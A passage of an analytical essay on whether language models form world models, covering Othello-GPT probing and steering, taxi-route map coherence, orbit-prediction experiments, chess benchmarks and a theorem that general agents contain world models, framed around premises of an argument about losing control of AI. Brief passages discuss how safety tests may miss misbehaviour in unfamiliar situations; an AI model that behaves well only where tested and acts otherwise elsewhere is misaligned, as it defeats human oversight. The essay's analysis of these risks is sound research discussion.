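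As the title suggests, the paper treats the lack of understanding as a danger. People can't help reading fluent text as if somebody meant it and would answer for it, and several of the harms in the paper follow from that habit. A model repeats the prejudices of the web in confident prose. An extremist group could cheaply fill a message board with imaginary supporters. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also objects to the energy that large models use and to training data too vast for anyone to check. It draws no conclusion about machines escaping human control.

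In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter's "hypothetical risks" drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

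Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute Gebru founded, are blunter in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They say that estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone, rest on "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They would rather talk about people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a thief. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender called doomerism "another kind of AI hype", since telling people your system could kill them all is a way of telling them it's powerful.

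Their position hasn't softened since. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote the book's line that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin", because both think AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces an interview with Gebru by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) quotes Bender urging regulators to pay attention to "the real harms" to the environment, labour, education and healthcare.

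Most of this argument is about the effects of talking about extinction. Such talk may well distract regulators and flatter AI companies, but a warning can have both effects and still be true. The coin comparison also doesn't fit everybody, since people who sign a letter asking companies to stop presumably think that stopping is possible.

The claim that nobody is building anything autonomous and powerful is the part that bears on whether the warnings are true. For language models, Bender and Hanna's case rests heavily on the idea that these models only arrange bits of words plausibly, and that idea has led to bad predictions since 2020. The blog post *"The AI Con" Con* complains that their book's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate enough in 2020. That is a fair criticism of what the book says about chatbots, but not of what it says about wrongful arrests, which happened regardless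 of what chatbots can do.

### Danger without meaning

Even if Bender and Koller are right that no language model has ever meant anything, their thought experiment suggests that such a system could still be dangerous. O doesn't understand a word of English and wishes A no harm, yet it cuts the cable, impersonates B and leaves A relying on it when her life is at stake. A dies partly because, without her knowing it, nobody who could have helped her is on the line.

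People could also lose control of an AI agent that doesn't understand meaning, because a computer carries out a command to delete a folder regardless of what the sender had in mind. Agents also have unusually direct access to the things that computer terms refer to. Bender and Koller allow that communicative intents can be about bank accounts and computer file systems. An agent that deletes a file, lists the folder and finds the file gone has interacted with what "file" refers to, so it either has some grounding or can do the task without it.

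If the prediction about performance were right and systems trained on text always broke down in new situations, people could protect themselves from a troublesome one by doing something it hadn't seen before. That would support the need premise much better than Searle's argument, which allowed the machine to behave perfectly. The prediction may still have some force for physical work, since a chatbot can't lash a stone to a stick. But A only asked O how to build the weapon, and a system that can answer her can also answer someone who is planning an attack.

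## Othello and chess: does a text predictor learn the board?

It is easier to test what a model has learned about a board game than what the octopus could have worked out about the islands, because nobody can list everything there is to know about an island. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, then looked inside it for a representation of the board.

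In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may flip many times in a game, so the list of moves shows which squares are full, but working out the colour of each disc from it takes a lot of work. Without the colours, a player can't tell which moves are legal.

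The network, called Othello-GPT, had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Nobody gave it the rules, or any sign that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. It learned like any language model, by predicting the next token. One version trained on about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. Li and colleagues then gave each version the beginnings of games it hadn't trained on and checked whether its top prediction was a legal move. The prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% before training.

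Memorizing games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in another run the researchers deleted every game that began with one of them (C5) from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and changing it

As Othello-GPT processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers. If the network keeps track of the board, those numbers should encode the position. To check, the researchers trained *probes*, small separate networks that take the numbers from one layer and predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. If the best probe had been computing the position itself from traces of the moves, the probe on the untrained copy should have done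 about as well.

These probes had two layers, though, and simpler ones that used only a weighted sum always got at least 20% of squares wrong. The more computing a probe does, the less clear it is that the board was already in the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved this problem by changing the labels. Othello-GPT always predicts a move for the player whose turn it is, and legality depends on which discs belong to that player, whatever their colour. When the probes had to answer "mine", "yours" or "empty", a weighted sum got 99.6% of squares right. If x is the list of 512 numbers, the whole probe for one square is

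p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights that gives each of the three answers a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. So each fact of the form "C4 is mine" corresponds to a single direction in the network's activity.

A probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. Something has been calling out legal moves in your Othello game, and you find a grid of two sorts of seeds that shows the exact position. The grid is evidence that the caller is keeping track of the board, but not that it bases its calls on that record. To check, you could swap one seed for the other sort and listen to whether the next call fits the altered grid.

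Both teams did the equivalent. They took a partly finished game, changed the network's activity in the middle of its computation so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, and let the network finish. Li and colleagues adjusted the numbers in many small steps. Nanda and colleagues found that a single addition was enough:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the direction for, say, "C4 is mine", and α sets the size of the edit. The list of moves stayed the same, but the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. If the network made no use of its internal board, they should have stayed the same too. Judged against the altered board, the predictions contained about 2.7 mistakes on average without the edit and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves they included and legal moves they left out.

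The experiment's most convincing result comes from 1,000 of these tests that Li and colleagues also ran on boards no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 mistakes with the edit, against 2.59 without it. No training game could have included such a board, so the network can't have memorized which moves usually follow it.

### A board built from rules of thumb

Researchers who examined the network's internals nevertheless found something much like a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that an earlier team had identified. It becomes active when the last move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it then shifts the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is only roughly right, since it ignores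 what colour those discs were, and it covers only part of one row. Later layers usually correct its mistakes.

Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules in one layer with 2,048 neurons. For 913 of them, the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board predicted the neuron's activity well. The rest didn't fit any compact rule. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs, the network got worse mainly at the moves that pattern made legal. The damage was far from total, so the network must have other ways of finding those moves.

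Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in these endgames, which suggests that it uses the board alongside the cruder method.

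None of this shows that the network lacks a world model. Some of its rules of thumb work out the board and others use the board to find legal moves, so in this case the world model is made of heuristics. The network's design also limits how it can track the board. An ordinary program would keep one record of the board and update it after each move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, Othello-GPT would need about as many layers as a game has moves (up to 60) to do that, and it has eight. Instead, it has to work out the position more or less afresh every time.

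Learning a board this way seems to take an enormous amount of data, whereas a person can pick up Othello's rules in a few minutes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the same games. After two million random games, the models still made illegal moves between 8% and 17% of the time. They all fell below 0.1% only with the full set, which was roughly ten times as large, and even then they got between 3% and 6% wrong when they had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the models worse at the game.

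Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, and the results do count against the claim that a system with no grasp of meaning can only give memorised responses. Bender and Koller could still reply that a network may represent the layout of the board without any idea that it concerns discs, just as the octopus has no idea what a coconut is. But the layout is what matters for understanding in the practical sense.

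Two studies from 2026 suggest that the internal board is more than a long list of local tricks. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on a mixture of two games with conflicting rules. In one variant, for example, trapped discs vanish instead of changing colour. The networks learned both games and used a largely shared board for them, so a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. When an opening was legal in both games, the researchers could make a network apply either set of rules by steering its middle layers. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Sudoku. A network trained on worked solutions solved 97.5% of new puzzles, and its internal model was organised around rows, columns and boxes, as the rules of Sudoku are, rather than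 single squares.

### Marcus and the illegal queen

In his June 2025 essay, Gary Marcus called the Othello work the "only solid result" of its kind, but he still called it an "alleged" world model.

Marcus asks for a persistent, stable and updatable record of the kind found in ordinary software, such as the chess program Alan Turing designed in the late 1940s. That program kept a representation of the board and updated it after every move, as the best chess programs still do. Nobody can point to such a record inside ChatGPT. Marcus considers the reinforcement-learning sense of "world model" in a footnote, but his intuition is that functions of that kind won't be enough for general AI.

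Othello-GPT partly meets his standard. Researchers can read and change the network's representation of each square, much as a programmer could with a record, but the network recomputes the position at every turn instead of storing it.

Marcus's main evidence is chess. Chatbots play the first few moves decently, he argues, because those moves are common in the training data and a model can repeat them without any idea of the board. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and their play breaks down. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight and explained why, but it made that move in a game one of his readers sent him. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better when the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tried it. It once tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king, and Acher could force an illegal move after as few as four moves.

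This is a real failing, the same gap between definition and use that Mancoridis and colleagues found with rhyme schemes. But illegal moves don't establish Marcus's conclusion that the models never form a proper model of the board at all, because a system can represent the board and get part of it wrong. The championship version of Othello-GPT broke the rules about once in 20 moves, and a probe could still read more than 90% of its squares correctly.

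Marcus also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a world model in a more complicated game, but others already had some evidence of one in chess. Li and colleagues built on a 2021 study by Toshniwal and others, in which a network trained on lists of chess moves predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the board. Chawla and colleagues cite 2024 work by Adam Karvonen that found representations of the position inside chess-playing networks. These were specialist networks, so they don't show that a general chatbot represents the board internally, and in 2025 the evidence on chatbots favored Marcus's view.

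### How chatbots play chess in 2026

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested his explanation more carefully. They asked chatbots for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were well-known opening positions that had each come up at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. Another third came from starting a normal game and playing 20 random legal moves. For the rest, a program scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces a side over the board. The rules are identical in all three cases, so a player who has learned them shouldn't break them more often because a position looks odd. The models' rates of illegal moves were as follows:

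| Model | Well-known openings | After 20 random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A specialist chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, made no illegal moves in any of them.

These figures come from the lowest reasoning settings, where a model answers almost at once. They also count answers in the wrong notation as illegal. About 14% of Claude's answers had that fault, so its rates overstate how often it broke the rules of chess, although the researchers found the same pattern when they checked a second notation. They had no human players to compare with. They gave the models each position as a line of text, so the test measures applying the rules to a given board, not keeping track of a game. *ChessQA* (2025) mentions tests in which models had to rebuild the board from a list of moves, and they failed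 in long games.

Models play much better when they reason before moving. Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a moderate reasoning setting, where it produced about 17,000 tokens, or some 50 pages, for each scattered position. They measured how much each move worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With reasoning, the average loss fell from about 850 to 300 in scattered positions, which is still bad chess, and from about 50 to 12 in familiar openings. The researchers concluded that reasoning mostly amplifies memory, because the percentage improvement was smaller in the scattered positions. That conclusion is doubtful, since the absolute improvement was by far the largest there, where the model had least to remember. A simpler possibility is that a model that reasons at length can write down where the pieces are and check each move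 against that list, which would be something like the record Marcus wants, in plain text.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models. None could beat an engine that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to a player that moved at random. But o3 made illegal moves only 2.1% of the time in the "blindfold" mode, which is hard to explain if it had no internal model of the board. A much smaller model trained specifically for chess made illegal moves 30.7% of the time, which fell to 0.2% when it was given a list of the legal moves.

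The best general models have since improved at chess. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a large gain between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on a chess leaderboard for reasoning models, with a rating of 1869. A person with that rating would be a strong club player, though ratings from a contest among AI models don't translate exactly to human ones.

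Pleiss and colleagues also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles on which the leading models scored below 1% when it came out. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test chess, the reported gain is a good reason not to assume that the weaknesses of the models Pleiss and colleagues tested will last.

Engineers can also give a language model a separate network that reads the board. Researchers at Princeton did this in October 2026 with Queen, which contains a network from Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen explains its moves in words and has a rating of 2697, which is grandmaster level. With the chess network removed, its rating dropped to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games. The remaining model was small and had learned to rely on that network,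 so the drop is weak evidence about what large models can learn for themselves. The combination's success matters more for the persistence premise, because if language models never learn a good enough world model of some domain, developers may be able to attach one.

### Worlds with more in them than a board

The Othello results refute the strongest version of the lack premise, which is that a system trained only to predict text can't form a world model. But Othello, unlike most of the world, has just 64 squares, fixed rules and a complete record of past moves. The tests also don't show that the network could plan, because it only had to name legal moves, good or bad.

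Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to what an agent needs. They trained two fairly small language models to predict the results of an agent's actions, such as opening a drawer, in several text-based environments. The predictions matched the real result exactly more than 99% of the time in a simulated household and more than 98% in a simulated science laboratory. The rate was 77% to 79% in an online shop and about 49% with a varied collection of software tools, though exact matching is a harsh test when the same result can be worded in many ways.

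Errors in the shop also added up over several steps. The researchers had agents carry out tasks while one of the two models predicted the result of each action, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents that had worked in the real environment throughout. In the shop, they succeeded 67% as often.

Part of the difference comes from missing information rather than a limit on what language models can represent. The models received a full description of the household at the start, while most of the shop's stock stayed hidden. Nobody can predict a shop's search results without knowing what it sells. A larger model wouldn't solve that problem, but an agent that could look around the shop first might.

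A critic can fairly say that the world models inside language models are patchy and often fail in unfamiliar or open-ended situations. That is a weaker claim than saying AI systems lack world models, and it is less reassuring about the danger. Computers are in some ways more like Othello than like a kitchen, because commands follow fixed rules and a system can usually check what a command did. An agent could therefore have a good model of a computer network and a poor one of nearly everything else.

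## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: good predictions from a wrong model

Othello-GPT almost always named a legal move, and researchers who looked inside it found a mostly correct representation of the board. Legal moves are much easier to check than internal representations, but *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the former don't guarantee that the latter are correct.

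The researchers used Manhattan instead of a board game. They combined records of real taxi rides with a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the list of directions between them (north, east, east and so on), and the networks learned to predict the next direction. The examples didn't include the street layout. If a network could infer it from the examples, you could build a navigation app without mapping the city.

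The researchers generated three sets of routes and trained separate networks on each. The first set contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the length of every street, roughly imitating the effect of traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, which took indirect paths to the destination.

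All the networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of the complete routes they produced were valid, and 97% of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible.

### A town with four streets

A much smaller town shows that a program can get such scores without a map. Suppose a taxi drives around a town with one square block and a two-way street along each side. The program always predicts the opposite of the taxi's last move, so if the taxi has just gone north, it predicts south. The taxi can always go back the way it came, so every prediction is legal and the program scores 100%.

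A ride that goes north and then east ends at the same north-east corner as a ride that goes east and then north. From that corner, the taxi can leave to the west or the south. But the program allows only west after the first ride and only south after the second, so it treats one corner as two different places.

The program also treats two corners as one. It predicts south both at the north-west corner, after a ride north, and at the north-east corner, after a ride east and then north. But the taxi could also go east from the north-west corner and west from the north-east corner. If workmen closed the street south of the taxi, the program would still send it into the barrier, even though the other street was open.

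Vafa and colleagues give a similar example based on Connect Four. On a board with 1,000 rows, where play continues until every column is full, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move more than 99% of the time.

### Testing for a coherent map

Their two tests look for the mistakes in the four-street town. Write q(s) for the situation a route s leads to, meaning the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Write L(s) for all the continuations the network accepts after that route, where accepting one means giving every step in it a probability above 1%. A network with a correct map should satisfy both of these conditions:

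if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂)

if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then L(s₁) ≠ L(s₂)

The *compression* test checks the first condition. It takes two routes to the same place and tests whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes passed only 10% of the time, the one trained on altered street lengths 5%, and the one trained on random walks 50%.

The *distinction* test checks the second condition, and also whether the continuations differ in the right way. Of the differences the random-walk network drew between places, 99% were real, and it found nearly all the differences it should have. For the shortest-route network, only 35% were real, and it found 20% of those it should have. The 20% figure is slightly unfair, because a network trained only on shortest routes should assign a very low probability to a legal but pointless loop. But that doesn't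 explain why 65% of the differences it drew weren't real.

The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They kept every intersection in its true position and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. On the resulting map, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they inserted such errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

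### One wrong turn

Does a bad map matter if the taxi arrives? To find out, Vafa and colleagues overruled the networks now and then, sending the taxi down a randomly chosen legal street and leaving the network to find its way from there. This is how many rides were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
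| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of rides would include at least one. Yet 31% of rides in the 1% row failed, so apparently a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

The random-walk network held up far better, although it fell to 51% at the highest rate when the researchers always chose the street it had ranked least likely. Likewise, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both coherence tests and coped with forced moves, while the championship version did badly on the tests and broke down as soon as the researchers forced moves. Random games take a network into many more positions, though they are a poor guide to winning.

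### Was the map wrong, or did the network lose its place?

All of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found a very good map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy, and a probe recovered 89.2% of the streets.

The network also used the map. In 200 trials, the researchers edited its activity to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection beside the destination. In 93% of the trials, the network then output the correct turn for the new position, which it never did without the edit.

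The network went wrong when it sometimes lost track of where the taxi was. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep their codes separate. When a ride has gone on for a long time and the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's position weakens, and the code for another intersection can override it. The network then gives directions that would work elsewhere in Manhattan. Long rides that were still far from the destination accounted for 0.1% of the positions in training but 5.4% in the test that produced the impossible map. Detours make this situation more common because they keep moving the taxi away from its destination.

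Strengthening the position signal raised the network's success rate in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and its compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The claim that this network had an incoherent map was therefore too strong, though more than a quarter of its detoured rides still failed with the stronger signal.

The other two networks did have bad maps. On the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the one trained on altered street lengths.

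The study also helps explain why next-turn tests miss the problem. Intersections with the same legal exits have similar codes, so when the network confuses two intersections, the turn it picks is often legal at both. It can have the taxi's location wrong for a while before it picks an impossible turn.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trace the weakness to the way these networks learn. Because a network can look back at any earlier turn, ordinary training doesn't require it to condense the ride into a current position. They also train the network to predict its own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks, the one with this extra goal captured 94.8% of the streets and the ordinary one 81.9%. The gain on detours was only about one percentage point.

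### Kepler without Newton

A system can also have a model that is right for one question and useless for the next. Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to a great many other problems too:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law.

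The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on small sets of examples from a new task and observed how it generalised. They reasoned that a few examples are consistent with many rules, so the way a network generalises from them shows what it assumes. A network that had learned Newton's physics should make similar predictions for two moments when the masses, relative positions and velocities are similar. This network often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for similar ones.

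In the most striking test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the strength of gravity in thousands of solar systems, then had a program search for a short formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

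They also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the true force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer that a law they could easily have stated applied. It is fair to test this, but five solar systems is a small sample and the models date from 2025.

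Two groups repeated the orbit experiment in 2026, and both got results much closer to Newton's laws. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original study's poorer result on how it encoded positions. The study sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network never learned this well enough to work out distances accurately.

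Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then varied how many past positions they gave the network. With the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and force less well (an R² of about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded force almost perfectly (about 0.999). The network that fitted ellipses was better at predicting far ahead, so nothing in ordinary training favored replacing its model with Newton's. But that model wouldn't help much in predicting how the planets would move around a heavier sun.

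The other reply is that the test was flawed. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the extra training erased physics the network had already learned. They trained a simple probe to read the force from a network of the same size, without changing the network itself. On new solar systems, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network's own answers after full retraining. A formula fitted to the readings included a 1/r² term, plus a leftover term that Newton's law doesn't have.

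Internò and colleagues think the retraining damaged the model because every example had a star of the same mass. That would explain the failure on our own solar system, where all the planets orbit one sun. It explains the five nonsense laws less well, since Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of many different masses for that test.

The replies make it hard to claim that a network trained to predict orbits learns no physics, but they don't change its poor performance on the new task. A network may contain something close to the right law and still give nonsensical answers after further training, and knowing that it once contained that law doesn't help people who rely on its answers.

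### From small networks to large ones

Critics often cite these experiments as evidence about chatbots. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a "foundation model", since it is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. The network was also trained only on coordinates, whereas chatbots' training data includes physics textbooks.

Size alone may not be the answer, though. In the taxi experiments, a smaller random-walk network coped with detours better than the big one, 77.5% to 63.1%, and the choice of training routes mattered most. With small networks, researchers know the truth and can check the model against it. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa's hope that such cases will serve as "a kind of test bed". These cases prove that a system can predict almost perfectly with a bad model, but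 they don't show how often that happens in a system trained on most of the internet.

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested several large models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible (a compression score of 0.21).

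A more recent test, *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), gives a model the rules of a small world of about 250 cells, its starting state and a list of events, such as an object sliding until it hits an obstacle. The model must then write out the whole final state without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole state right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. Claude 5 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar scores after one event, but after eight Claude was well ahead of the other two.

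The drop from 95% to 13% is probably a different kind of failure from the collapse of the taxi networks. A model with a 5% chance of slipping at each event and no way to recover would be right about 4% of the time after 64 events (0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04), and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than that. After 16 events, most of its wrong answers were off by five cells or fewer. It seems to apply the right rules but make occasional mistakes in a long calculation. An agent with access to a computer could also write a short program to apply the rules, which the test didn't allow.

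Systems that don't predict text can also perform well with a wrong model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems that learn a separate world model for use in control, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when their world models made bad predictions only a few steps ahead. When the researchers removed the other learned parts of TD-MPC2 and let it plan with its world model alone, the versions that worked from camera images did badly on two of the three tasks, so the other parts had been compensating for a poor model.

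### Weak in new conditions, and hard to test

The taxi results are somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about losing control of AI. The shortest-route network fails in new situations, as Bender and Koller expected their octopus to, so people could defeat it by closing a single street. These results are the best support so far for the need premise.

This only covers systems with narrow training, however. The random-walk network coped well with a 10% chance of detours. Developers now train agents partly by trial and error, which is much more like wandering around Manhattan than memorising the best routes. A theorem also shows, roughly, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a fairly accurate world model. AI systems broad enough to count as advanced are therefore the least likely to have a map as bad as the shortest-route network's.

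The same results are a reason to worry about accidents. A company choosing between the shortest-route network and the random-walk network might test both on ordinary rides and find that each succeeds 99% of the time. Those figures wouldn't show that, with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, one network will complete every ride and the other only 8%. The company could find this out by testing with detours, but only if it thought of them, and the world can differ from a test in many other ways.

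Safety tests have the same weakness. An agent may behave well in thousands of trials because it learned which actions people approve of in situations like those. We can infer little from that record about how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, where its other abilities may still work. The shortest-route networks are a small example. Beckmann and colleagues found that these networks had hardly any map, but did have an internal signal that pushed the taxi towards its destination. After a detour, such a network can keep steering towards its destination down streets that don't exist.

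## A theorem: broadly competent agents must contain a world model

In the taxi experiments, the network trained on the widest range of rides had by far the best map. Perhaps a system with a bad world model can perform well only on a narrow range of tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a result often cited as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. But almost any fixed rule counts as a "model" in their result, even one that takes the same action in every situation. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued instead that a robot that keeps looking and reacting doesn't need to represent its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. Many developers have since built agents without designing a world model into them. Richens and colleagues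 at Google DeepMind showed that such an agent must have learned a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. Anyone who can give the agent goals and see the first action it takes toward each one can work out that model.

### The setting and the bound

The theorem uses "world model" in the reinforcement-learning sense, a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. P is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

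A goal is a series of things to bring about in order, each either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of things in the series is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself, through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that every repair step works with the chance of finding an engineer.

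The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it. It does assume that the agent never chooses at random, and that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, an agent with a δ of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

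|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, and enough depth can make up for frequent failure. Suppose an action works with probability 0.7. If an agent is perfect on goals up to depth 21, its choices reveal that probability to within 0.15. If an agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals up to depth 2,001, its choices reveal the probability to within 0.05.

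### Finding where the choice switches

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a robot arm can try to pick up a cup, and each try works with probability 0.7. A researcher who wants to know what the agent has learned about this gives it the following goal. Press the left button, then try the action ten times and succeed at most k times. Or press the right button, then try it ten times and succeed more than k times. The agent has to make all ten tries either way, so the only thing it can usefully decide is which button to press. These are its chances for a few values of k:

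| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

A perfect agent switches buttons at k = 7. The researcher divides 7 by the ten tries and gets the probability, 0.7, without watching the arm pick up anything.

Ten tries give only a rough estimate, because the agent would also switch at 7 if the true probability were 0.65 or 0.74. More tries would narrow the range. The estimate is less precise if the agent is imperfect. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse button when the two chances are fairly close, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. It can't switch at 5, because the worse button there has less than a fifth of the better one's chance.

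Each try adds two items to the goal (get into position and act, then get the required result), and the button adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. The agent doesn't need to store the number 0.7 explicitly, but if it behaved as though the number were 0.4, it would press the wrong button too often to be as competent as the theorem assumes.

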